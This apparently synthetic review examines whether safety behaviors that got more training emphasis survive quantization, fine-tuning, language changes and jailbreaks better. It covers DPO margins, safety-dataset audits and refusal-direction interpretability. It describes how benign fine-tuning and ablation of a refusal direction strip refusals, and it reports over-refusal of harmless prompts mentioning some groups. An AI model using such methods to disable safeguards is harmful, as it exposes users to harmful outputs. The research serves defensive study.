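# Uneven robustness of trained behaviors across categories that received different alignment emphasis

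## Training emphasis, perturbation and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, decline to help with crimes and avoid stereotypes. In this further training, developers give some kinds of harm, demographic groups and languages far more attention than others. Researchers want to know whether the behaviors that got more attention are more robust, meaning more likely to persist when someone compresses the model, trains it again, addresses it in another language or tries to trick it.

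People often use a different version of a model from the one its developer tested. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies, and that people assume a copy refuses the same requests as the original. If categories that received little training fail first in these copies, an average over all categories can hide those failures.

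### From pretraining to refusals

Training begins with pretraining on general text. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not consistently refuse any kind of request. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3, a model with openly published training data, at each stage from this point onward. They gave it harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of risk, and had a second model judge the answers. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests.

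Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model imitates those answers. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, this stage alone cut the unsafe rate to 3.0%.

Then comes preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler: as the overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it works straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no reward model. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how a model's values change over these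 stages, gives the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to an answer y to a request x:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model (normally the same model before this stage), β is a constant, and Z(x) depends only on the request. Z(x) therefore cancels when the reward of the rejected answer is subtracted from that of the chosen one. The difference is the amount by which training has widened the model's preference for the chosen answer. DPO increases this difference pair by pair. Its loss function flattens as the difference grows, so more pairs of a kind that the model already ranks correctly have less and less effect.

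Refusal training applies these same methods to harmful requests, with refusal as the favored answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI organizes it. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy, and each category has a written specification of what counts as unsafe. In the newer method, used for GPT-5, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, which reduces the whole reward to 0, while a borderline violation reduces it only partly.

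Later stages can also undo some of this work. In Olmo 3, DPO raised the unsafe rate again, and the final Instruct model's rate was 3.9%. The rise was larger on a second test set, AILuminate, from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% in the final model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in safety in Tulu 3, another openly documented model. With up to ten tries per request, ready-made attack templates succeeded on 50% of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after DPO and 90% in the final version. One possible reason is that people sometimes prefer a harmful answer, so preference data alone may not make a model safe (*Suan*, 2026). More training overall therefore does not necessarily mean more training in a particular behavior.

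### Categories, emphasis and perturbations

Depending on the study, a category is a language, a demographic group or a type of harm such as fraud. Alignment emphasis is the amount of training attention a category received through examples, optimization (such as heavier penalties) or dedicated safeguards. The examples can be counted when developers publish their data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 mix, which has about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, or roughly 0.5% and 1.5%. Counting examples for each harm type in this way would directly measure part of the emphasis. Researchers can also vary the emphasis deliberately and measure the effect. Most researchers do neither and instead assume, for example, that English got more safety training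 than a language with few speakers online.

A perturbation is a change to the model or its input after alignment. Four kinds matter here.

- Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits; at 4 bits, each weight takes one of only sixteen values. Pruning removes weights or larger parts of the model.
- Fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually to fit the model to a task. It can weaken refusals even if the data contain nothing harmful.
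- A change of language puts a request to the model in a language other than the one that dominated its safety training.
- An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, rewords or disguises a harmful request so that the model answers it.

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026), a paper on making safety training more robust, distinguishes engineered attacks from generic disturbances such as rounding error. The difference affects any comparison between categories, because attackers can keep trying until they find a weak spot, while rounding error has no target.

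### The hypothesis and two rivals

The hypothesis is that behaviors trained more heavily survive perturbation better. This assumes that more training on a category gives the model a stronger preference for the trained response there, and that a stronger preference is harder to overturn. The second assumption has good support. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely as confident ones to change under quantization. The DPO formula makes the first assumption plausible, but it is less certain, since a model might learn to refuse the particular requests in its training data without learning much about the category they came from.

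Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to break a model and found that, within a single model, the amount varied up to about fivefold across harm categories. Uneven training emphasis would be expected to produce such differences, but the study did not vary the amount of safety data per category, so they could have other causes.

One rival explanation is that all categories share a single safeguard and weaken together. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safety-aligned models on just 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model favored words that open a refusal and words that open a compliant answer. Their refusal–compliance margin is the score of the strongest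 refusal word minus the score of the strongest compliance word. After the harmless training, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and reached a higher level, so the margin never turned positive.

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a narrow route near the model's output. As part of their evidence, they measured how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its weights. For refusals, 49% of that sensitivity lay along the leading directions, one per block of weights, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. If every harm type depends on this route, damaging it would weaken refusals of fraud and weapons requests alike, however many training examples each category received. But the margin they report is an average over harmful prompts, so some harm types could still fail sooner, and *The Role of Fine-grained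 Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found that category-specific signals also influence refusal.

The other rival explanation is that some requests are harder to recognize as harmful. Yuan and colleagues report that o3, an OpenAI model with conventional refusal training, fully answered a terse technical question about pyrotechnics but refused when asked for the same information in slightly more explicit words. If requests for help with fraud tend to look like ordinary business correspondence, while requests about weapons tend to name the weapon, the two categories would differ in robustness even if developers had trained them equally. In that case, the gap should shrink once researchers match the prompts for how openly they state the harm, whereas it should persist if training emphasis is the cause.

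### Starting level and loss

"More robust" can mean a higher starting level, which is how often a model behaves as trained before the perturbation, or a smaller loss, which is how much of that behavior disappears. Suppose a model refuses 99% of weapons requests and 70% of fraud requests, and after compression it refuses 80% and 60%. The model refuses weapons requests more often both before and after compression, but its refusal rate also falls more for weapons, by 19 percentage points compared with 10 for fraud.

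The scale can also determine which category appears less robust. If failures rise from 1% to 5% in one category and from 40% to 50% in another, the second has the larger increase in percentage points, 10 against 4. An odds ratio divides the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) afterward by the odds before. By that measure the first category lost more robustness, with a ratio of 5.2 against 1.5. Percentage points show how many extra harmful answers reach users. Odds ratios are more sensitive near 0% and 100%, where a difference of a few points can change the odds several-fold.

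Research on image recognition has met the same problem. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared the accuracy of many image classifiers on familiar and on shifted data. The relation was closer to a straight line when accuracy was plotted on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds) or a probit scale (which converts each percentage into a position on the normal bell curve) than as plain percentages. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses a related remedy, effective robustness, which it defines as how far a model's accuracy after a shift exceeds that of a baseline with the same accuracy before the shift. Applied to safety categories, this would mean comparing a heavily trained category with a lightly trained one that performed equally well before the shift.

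Counting changed answers can overstate a model's loss of robustness, because some answers change from harmful to safe. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three small chat models, a mild compression, and started each reply with a few compliant words. The judged label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate of harmful answers did not measurably change.

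### A margin model

A category's margin is how strongly the model typically prefers the trained response to the alternative. Suppose one category has a margin of 3 and another has a margin of 1. Requests within a category vary, so each request's margin also includes a random disturbance from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model fails when the margin plus the disturbance is below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−m) for a margin m, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Now suppose a perturbation lowers both margins by the same amount.

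| Perturbation | Failures, margin 3 at the start | Failures, margin 1 at the start | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 16% | 16 |
| Both margins drop by 2 | 16% | 84% | 68 |
| Both margins drop by 5 | 98% | nearly 100% | 2 |

The gap between the categories widens and then closes as the perturbation grows. Two teams testing the same model could reach opposite conclusions about whether the category matters if one used a moderate perturbation and the other a severe one.

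Here too, which category loses more depends on how loss is stated. When the margins drop by 2, the weaker category loses more points (68, against 16 for the stronger), but the odds of failure rise more in the stronger category (by a factor of about 140, against about 28 for the weaker). When the margins drop by 5, the stronger category loses more points (98, against 84), although it still performs better than the weaker one.

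Both categories dropped by exactly the same amount, as they would if damage to one shared safeguard affected categories that began with different margins. Unequal losses therefore don't rule out a shared safeguard. They are also consistent with two versions of the hypothesis. Emphasis may give a category a larger starting margin, so that more of the behavior survives the same damage, or it may reduce the damage itself. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the margins, or at least comparing the categories on a scale where equal drops look equal. The probit scale does this in the present example, because each category moves by exactly 2 or 5 units on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) applied the same idea to image classifiers, comparing a classifier's skill with the normally distributed difficulty of the images.

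Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) ran the closest test of this picture on real models in *The Vulnerability Window*. They quantized reward models, the scoring models that choose the better of two answers. They treated rounding as pure noise with standard deviation σ and no overall drop, so that a choice with margin m flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ). Between 89% and 100% of flips occurred at margins within 2σ of zero. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, typically by 20 to 45%. It did worse on models that state their verdict in words. For one of these, it predicted that 23.6% of choices would flip, but 37.6% did, because choices with quite wide margins flipped as well. A chatbot that answers or refuses a request is more like the models that give verdicts in words than like a scoring model, so the worked numbers are an illustration, not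 a forecast.

Studies of other models also find that quantization mostly changes decisions made by narrow margins. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the 16% of questions on which one model was least sure accounted for 86% of the flips under one 4-bit format. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), which studies AI agents that call software tools, concludes that a model's failure rate before quantization and the failures that quantization adds both depend on how many of its decisions have thin margins. A category's starting level may therefore predict much of its loss, even without considering training emphasis.

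Researchers agree less on how a perturbation changes the margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found that rounding a small decision model lowered all margins by nearly the same amount and added noise, much as in the table. The drop was 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. The paper contrasts this with a proposal by Wu and colleagues, based on 16 language models, that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Halving the margins in the example, to 1.5 and 0.5, would give failure rates of 7% and 31%, and shrinking alone could not push either category past 50%. Perturbation can also reduce failures. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding made one small chat model more compliant with harmful requests in one test and another model less compliant in a different test.

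### What can pass for an effect of emphasis

A difference between categories can arise in several ways that have nothing to do with how hard developers trained them.

- Floor and ceiling effects. A category in which the model refuses only 5% of harmful requests cannot lose more than 5 points. At the other end, a test too easy to produce any failures shows no difference between a margin of 4 and a margin of 8.
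- Few prompts per category. The basic version of SORRY-Bench has ten prompts for each of its 44 categories, so one changed answer moves a category by 10 points, and two failures out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Even the total over all 440 prompts is unsteady. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same model on the same data with different random seeds and got harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.
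- Judges that err more in some categories. Most studies let a model label the answers. Kaya's judge found harm in 21.1% of one model's replies where human labels put it at 38.3%, mostly because the two treated replies cut off partway differently. The size of the error also depends on the material. When Hua and colleagues checked a judge's reports that an answer had changed between safe and unsafe, 90% were right on one dataset and 40% on another.
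- Prompts of unequal severity. One category's test prompts may ask for mild things and another's for catastrophic ones. Severity is hard to separate from emphasis, because developers have reason to train hardest against the worst harms, and a reward like OpenAI's penalizes severe violations most.
- The luck of a training run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often each jailbreak prompt worked on 150 small models. Two models from the same pretraining run, with safety training that differed only in the order of the examples, had nearly the same weak spots (a correlation of 0.984). With a new pretraining run on the same data the correlation fell to 0.811. They compared individual prompts rather than harm types, but a category with only ten prompts could easily inherit the quirks of a single run.

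## How unevenly safety data cover harm types and groups

To test whether heavily trained behaviors are more robust, researchers need to know which behaviors developers trained heavily. Developers of commercial chatbots mostly keep their training data private, so the evidence comes from public datasets and the partial accounts that developers publish.

### What the tests cover

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest count, covering 3,656 prompts from ten earlier datasets. GPT-4 sorted the prompts into harm categories. Four of the researchers reviewed the prompts it could not place, then added or split categories until they agreed on the final 44. System intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes had a disproportionate share of the prompts. Self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations of personal data had very few, and self-harm had about a third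 as many as fraud.

The ten datasets in the audit are benchmarks, which researchers use to test models that have already been trained, so the audit can't show whether models get more training against fraud than against self-harm. Some of the datasets are also very small, such as MaliciousInstruct and SimpleSafetyTests, which have 100 prompts each. The counts show where researchers look for failures and which harms dominate an average score, since a model that handled self-harm badly could still do well on most of these tests.

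The boundary between test and training data is not strict, however. *Disentangling Intent from Role*, a 2026 paper on resisting role-play attacks, used all 100 harmful prompts from the JBB-Behaviors benchmark for training. Conversely, the ALERT benchmark draws test prompts from a preference dataset. Developers may also train against whatever weaknesses a popular benchmark exposes. Even so, the audit by Xie and colleagues is at most indirect evidence about training.

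Harmful requests from real users cover a different mix of topics again. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, the harmful prompts in one large collection of chatbot conversations are mostly about hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. A developer who built training data from such conversations would emphasize different harms from one who copied the benchmarks.

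### What public training data cover

*BeaverTails* (2023) describes a question-and-answer dataset made for safety training, with 14 harm categories, and *SafeSteer* (2025) lists how many training examples carry each label. Violence has 79,544 examples, about 48 times as many as child abuse, which has 1,664. Financial and property crime has 28,769, privacy violations 14,774 and self-harm 2,024. Self-harm is scarce here, as in the benchmarks, but privacy is near the middle of the list.

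These numbers cannot be added up, because one example can carry several labels. Labels for discrimination and hate speech often occur together, with a correlation of 0.41. An imbalance can also pass from one dataset to the next. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which introduced a training method that scores helpfulness and harm separately, took most of its prompts from two earlier collections and added only a limited number of new ones.

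In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a more varied successor to BeaverTails. They suspected that BeaverTails was uneven because its prompts came from the internet. They prepared 30 example prompts per harm category and had language models write more, one category at a time, which produced 77.6% of the 44,600 prompts. Other models, fine-tuned only to follow instructions, then wrote the answers, producing 265,000 question–answer pairs.

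People and an AI system together labeled each pair for 19 kinds of harm. These are threats to national security, public health and public order; violence, physical harm and psychological harm; insults and discrimination; drugs, human trafficking and sexual content; economic crime, white-collar crime and cybercrime; privacy violations, copyright infringement and mental manipulation; and harm to the environment and animals.

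Each unsafe pair also has one of three severity levels:

- Minor harm is short-lived, and people can deal with it without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for a government or professional response. It can include a person's death.
- Severe harm typically affects whole groups and requires national or international resources.

The models that wrote the prompts had instructions to produce one question at each severity level, but 72.5% of the unsafe pairs were moderate, 14% severe and 13.5% minor. Ji and colleagues chart the shares of the 19 categories and plan to add data for under-represented ones.

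The two datasets also categorize harm differently. BeaverTails has separate categories for self-harm and child abuse, while PKU-SafeRLHF has neither. Its definitions include suicide under psychological harm and the exploitation of children under sexual content. Comparing how much the two datasets emphasize self-harm would require relabeling at least one of them.

### How the data treat demographic groups

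More attention to a group in the training data can make a model treat that group worse. The evidence comes from an audit of HH-RLHF, the Helpful and Harmless dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. For the "harmless" part, paid workers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, then marked the more harmful of two replies without having received a definition of harm.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, sorted the workers' prompts into ten groups by topic. Nine were racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence and drugs. The tenth was irrelevant prompts, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Self-harm did not form a separate group. The prompts ranged from jokes about alphabet soup to violent crime, and the dataset has no severity labels,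 so training weights them all equally.

The researchers also searched the prompts for 50 words that refer to identity. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, where people tried to provoke harmful replies. "Old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful part, where people asked for ordinary advice.

To see what models learn from this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, three older models without extensive safety training. They trained one version of each on the helpful part alone, one on the full dataset and one on a filtered dataset with no prompts containing an identity word. They then tested the models on safe and unsafe prompts, and on 50 prompts about discrimination with each of the 50 identity words inserted in turn.

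GPT-2 refused almost no unsafe prompts when trained only on the helpful part of the dataset. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. Among safe prompts that mentioned a group, it refused 92% of those mentioning "African American" and 88% of those mentioning "Hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". A Black user who asked it a harmless question about discrimination would usually get no answer. The model had apparently learned to associate some groups with harm.

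The filtered dataset partly tests the cause because it deliberately changes the emphasis. Without the identity words, GPT-2 refused 23% of safe prompts instead of 34%, and OPT refused 21% instead of 26%. Pythia's rate rose slightly, from 16% to 17%. But the filter also removed safety training in general, and GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 61% to 49%. Some of the improvement on safe prompts may come from less refusal training overall. The team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that also counts replies from a confused model.

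Too few safety examples about a group could instead leave it with less protection. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model behavior, found uneven protection across groups in models from several developers. It suggests that safety datasets concentrate on the most publicly visible kinds of abuse and contain too little of other kinds, such as abuse aimed at disabled people. This is an inference from the models' behavior, not from a count of their training data. The audit also warns that raw refusal rates can mislead, because a benchmark may contain more toxic prompts about one group than another.

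The workshop version of *Beyond the Safety Bundle* calls for preference data balanced across demographic groups. Equal numbers might not be enough, though. If a group is mentioned only in prompts that the model should refuse, adding more such prompts could strengthen the model's association of that group with harm. The data would also need to include safe prompts about the same group.

### Examples that teach the wrong lesson

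Counting examples can overstate how well a dataset covers safety, because many of them don't teach the model to behave safely. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Only 11.8% refused the request or explained why it was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or asking what the user meant. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

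In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) filtered their data before testing whether the order of training examples affects robustness. They used GPT-4o-mini to label both answers in 92,840 preference pairs as safe or unsafe, and kept the 10,931 pairs (11.8%) in which the chosen answer was labeled safe and the rejected one unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were labeled unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were labeled safe.

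The HH-RLHF figure does not mean that workers mislabeled 87.2% of the pairs. Kumar and colleagues used 49,388 single-turn pairs, more than the roughly 42,000 conversations in the entire harmless part, so some pairs must come from the helpful part. There, people chose the more useful answer to an ordinary question, and both answers would normally be safe. A model learns nothing about refusing from such pairs, and it learns the wrong behavior from some others. In one, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the rejected answer is the refusal.

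The PKU-SafeRLHF figure is harder to explain. In that dataset, "chosen" means only the safer of two answers, and both can be unsafe. But the judge labeled only about 10% of all answers in these pairs safe, whereas Ji and colleagues report that roughly half of their question–answer pairs are safe. Kumar and colleagues may have used an unusually harmful subset, or their judge may have been stricter. They checked the judge against people on 200 answers from the models they trained and found 93% agreement. Nearly all the errors were harmful answers that the judge had labeled safe. If it made the same kind of error on the datasets, it would have undercounted the harmful answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. The exact percentage is uncertain, but counting raw pairs clearly overstates how much refusal training these datasets provide.

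Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assign a harm type to every prompt in their filtered training set and in three benchmarks (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI), so the training and test data can be compared directly. The table gives the main harm types.

| Harm type | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% |
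| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Fraud and hacking are common in the tests and rare in the training set, while the reverse is true of privacy violations. Guessing this training set's emphasis from the benchmark audit would therefore have given the wrong answer for all three. The filter may have contributed to this, because the judge's definition of "unsafe" listed dangerous content, hate speech, sexual content and harassment but not fraud or privacy.

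### What developers add beyond examples

Even an accurate count would not show other decisions developers make, such as what they want the model to refuse. When Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models, GPT-4 answered most requests for advice on adult content, which OpenAI's guidelines allowed, while Gemini and Claude models refused most of them. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for legal, medical or similar professional advice. A low refusal rate in such a category may simply mean that the developer never tried to train refusals there.

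The reward used in training matters too. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models that had the same amount of safety training. One learned whether to refuse each request, and the other learned from the newer reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. Human reviewers rated a third fewer answers from the second model as clearly unsafe. Safety improved most on hateful requests with clear bad intent and on ambiguous requests related to crime, but fell slightly on openly criminal ones. Two categories with equal numbers of examples can therefore end up with different amounts of effective training.

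The same paper suggests where OpenAI concentrates its work. The company rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing so that the model withholds answers that would make a harmful act materially easier but can otherwise give general information. More than half of the roughly 9,000 test prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, and the rest covered erotic content, hate and private data. Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test with 620 prompts about biological risks, and the human reviewers looked only at illicit behavior. However, the test prompts came from ChatGPT users, so their mix partly reflects what people ask.

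The description of the training method doesn't include the number of examples for each category. An outsider can tell that biological risks got dedicated attention, but not how much they got compared with hate speech or self-harm. Open models such as Olmo 3 are therefore better suited to testing the hypothesis.

Developers can also put their effort into a separate classifier that screens requests or answers. *DT-Guard* (2026), which presents one such classifier, cut 1.1 million examples to about 812,000 and sampled them so that common risks, such as discrimination and illegal activities, would not crowd out rare ones, such as politically sensitive content. This effort would not show up in the training data of a chatbot that the classifier protects.

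A separate classifier also complicates tests of robustness. Compressing or fine-tuning the chatbot leaves the classifier intact, so protection against a harm the classifier covers could look robust even if the chatbot's own refusals had failed. Anyone running a copy of the chatbot without the classifier would lose that protection.

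## What refusals of different harms share inside the model

Whether uneven safety training makes some refusals less robust depends partly on whether they share a mechanism inside the model. If all refusals depend on one mechanism, they should weaken together, but training the model to refuse violent requests could also help it refuse requests about self-harm. If each harm has its own mechanism, training on other harms does little to strengthen refusals of a harm with few training examples, and the model can stop refusing that harm while still refusing the others. Researchers have looked for such mechanisms by measuring and changing the numbers that open models compute as they read a prompt.

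### Computing a refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model used in several of these studies, the list has 3,584 numbers, so each list marks a point in a 3,584-dimensional space.

To compute a refusal direction, researchers give the model one set of prompts that it should refuse and one set of harmless prompts. They record the activations at the same position each time, usually just before the answer begins. Then they average each set and subtract:

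r = (mean activation for prompts to refuse) − (mean activation for harmless prompts)

The result is an arrow from the harmless average to the other one. It may reflect topic or style as well as refusal, so researchers test it by changing the activations. Steering pushes the activations along the arrow, and ablation removes the part of them that lies along it. If the arrow controls refusal, steering should make the model refuse more often and ablation less often. Researchers compare two arrows using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

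In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that ablating one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and steering along it made models refuse harmless ones. This suggests that refusals of all harms depend on a single safeguard, so they should fail together. But as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues point out in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier work treated all safety violations as one class, so it could not show whether refusals of fraud and of hate speech differ.

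### A largely shared decision

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal in three chat models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B). Four types come from SORRY-Bench: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two contain general safety prompts from other datasets, and one comes from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The other four have little to do with harm and cover requests that are incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person.

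In Gemma, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Much of this spread arises because some of the directions are for refusals based on reasons other than harm. Among the four SORRY-Bench harm types, similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, with hate speech and crime the closest pair. When the researchers recomputed the direction for a single type from different samples of prompts, the similarity was at least 0.97. The harm types therefore differ measurably, but much less than the full set of refusal types does. Some of their similarity comes from the method, which computes all four directions by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts.

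Joad and colleagues then steered the models on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. At the main strength they report, in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the model refused at least 90% of the harmful prompts and at least 90% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the directions all work like a single control knob. However, differences between directions can't show up when a model is steered strongly enough to refuse almost everything. At a moderate strength in Gemma, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. The directions for the four harm types still had broadly similar effects, with refusal rates between 60% and 82%.

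Ablation is more informative here because it shows what existing refusals depend on. The researchers removed one general safety direction and tested 47 prompts of each type, all of which Gemma normally refused. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused afterward.

| Type of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
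| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Professional advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Incomplete request | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Ambiguous request | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |

Refusals of the four harm types nearly vanished together, whereas many refusals of impossible or unclear requests survived. Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of these prompts to begin with, so their figures don't measure how much each model lost. The difference in survival is good evidence that refusals of harmful requests depend on a common component. It is weaker evidence about milder damage, because removing the whole component is severe enough to hide differences between strong and weak categories, as in the earlier margin example.

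On a pool of harmful prompts of all types, removing directions computed from all 11 types together reversed 46% of refusals on average. Removing a direction computed from just one type had much less effect, reversing 0.4% of refusals for Gemma's hate-speech direction and 14% for its crime direction, even though the two directions are very similar. Similarity between directions is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing them. Joad and colleagues report results only for the pool and for two broad groups of types, so it is unclear whether removing the hate-speech direction mainly affects refusals of hate speech.

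Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the common component at a finer scale. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the team selected the 20 features that most influenced refusal in each of seven harm types. All seven types shared seven of their 20 features in Gemma and ten in Llama. Suppressing these shared features led to more harmful answers in every type than suppressing the features specific to that type. In Llama, suppressing only the specific features had little effect.

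Joad and colleagues found a similar overlap with longer lists. In a middle layer of Gemma, any two of the four SORRY-Bench types shared 95% or 96% of their 1,000 most refusal-related features. Two random lists of that length would overlap by about 6%.

The way Yeo and colleagues chose harm types limits what their result can show about neglected harms. They started from the 11 types in CatQA, a dataset of harmful questions, and kept only the seven that the chat models refused more than 80% of the time before any intervention. A type with a weak or separate safeguard would probably have been excluded.

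### Recognizing different harms

The features specific to one type of harm still play a role earlier in the process. Yeo and colleagues found that they tend to represent harmful subjects such as violence or drugs. Suppressing them cut the activity of the common refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for a much larger set of random features. Different harms thus seem to activate partly separate features, which then activate the same refusal features.

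An attack can interfere with either the harm features or the refusal features. When a disguised harmful request succeeded, the shared refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than they were for the undisguised request. The harm features were 49% less active in Gemma but only 10% less active in Llama. Llama apparently still detected much of the harm in requests that it went on to answer.

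*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* isolates what is specific to each harm. The researchers matched harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar topics, such as growing illegal cannabis and growing tomatoes. They computed one direction v_c for each of the 11 CatQA types and a general harm direction v_g from prompts of all types. Then they removed the overlap:

remainder = v_c − (v_c · u) u

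Here u is v_g scaled to length 1, and v_c · u measures how far v_c extends along u. The remainder is perpendicular to the general harm direction.

The researchers added each remainder to the activations for 100 harmless prompts and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The remainders for hate and adult content produced the most false alarms in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five, which include fraud and malware, had little or none. The types ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

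When the researchers instead counted how often the remainders made a model refuse harmless requests, the rankings agreed less well (0.59 to 0.80). A remainder could also strongly affect a model's judgments of harm but rarely make it refuse. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by just 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%.

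The general harm direction may already cover fraud, so a weak remainder for fraud doesn't mean that models fail to recognize it. The experiment added signals to harmless prompts but didn't remove them from harmful ones. It therefore shows that type-specific signals can influence refusal, but not that refusing a particular harm requires them. The remainders usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, which fits Yeo and colleagues' account of separate routes that converge.

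The ability to recognize harm may also come from a different stage of training than refusal does. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed Olmo 3 through its published training stages. The model's representation of moral content was close to its pretrained form early on, and later training rotated it by about 40 degrees without rebuilding it. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model, so later training must have created most of it. Ablating that direction ended refusals in one test but barely changed the model's moral judgments.

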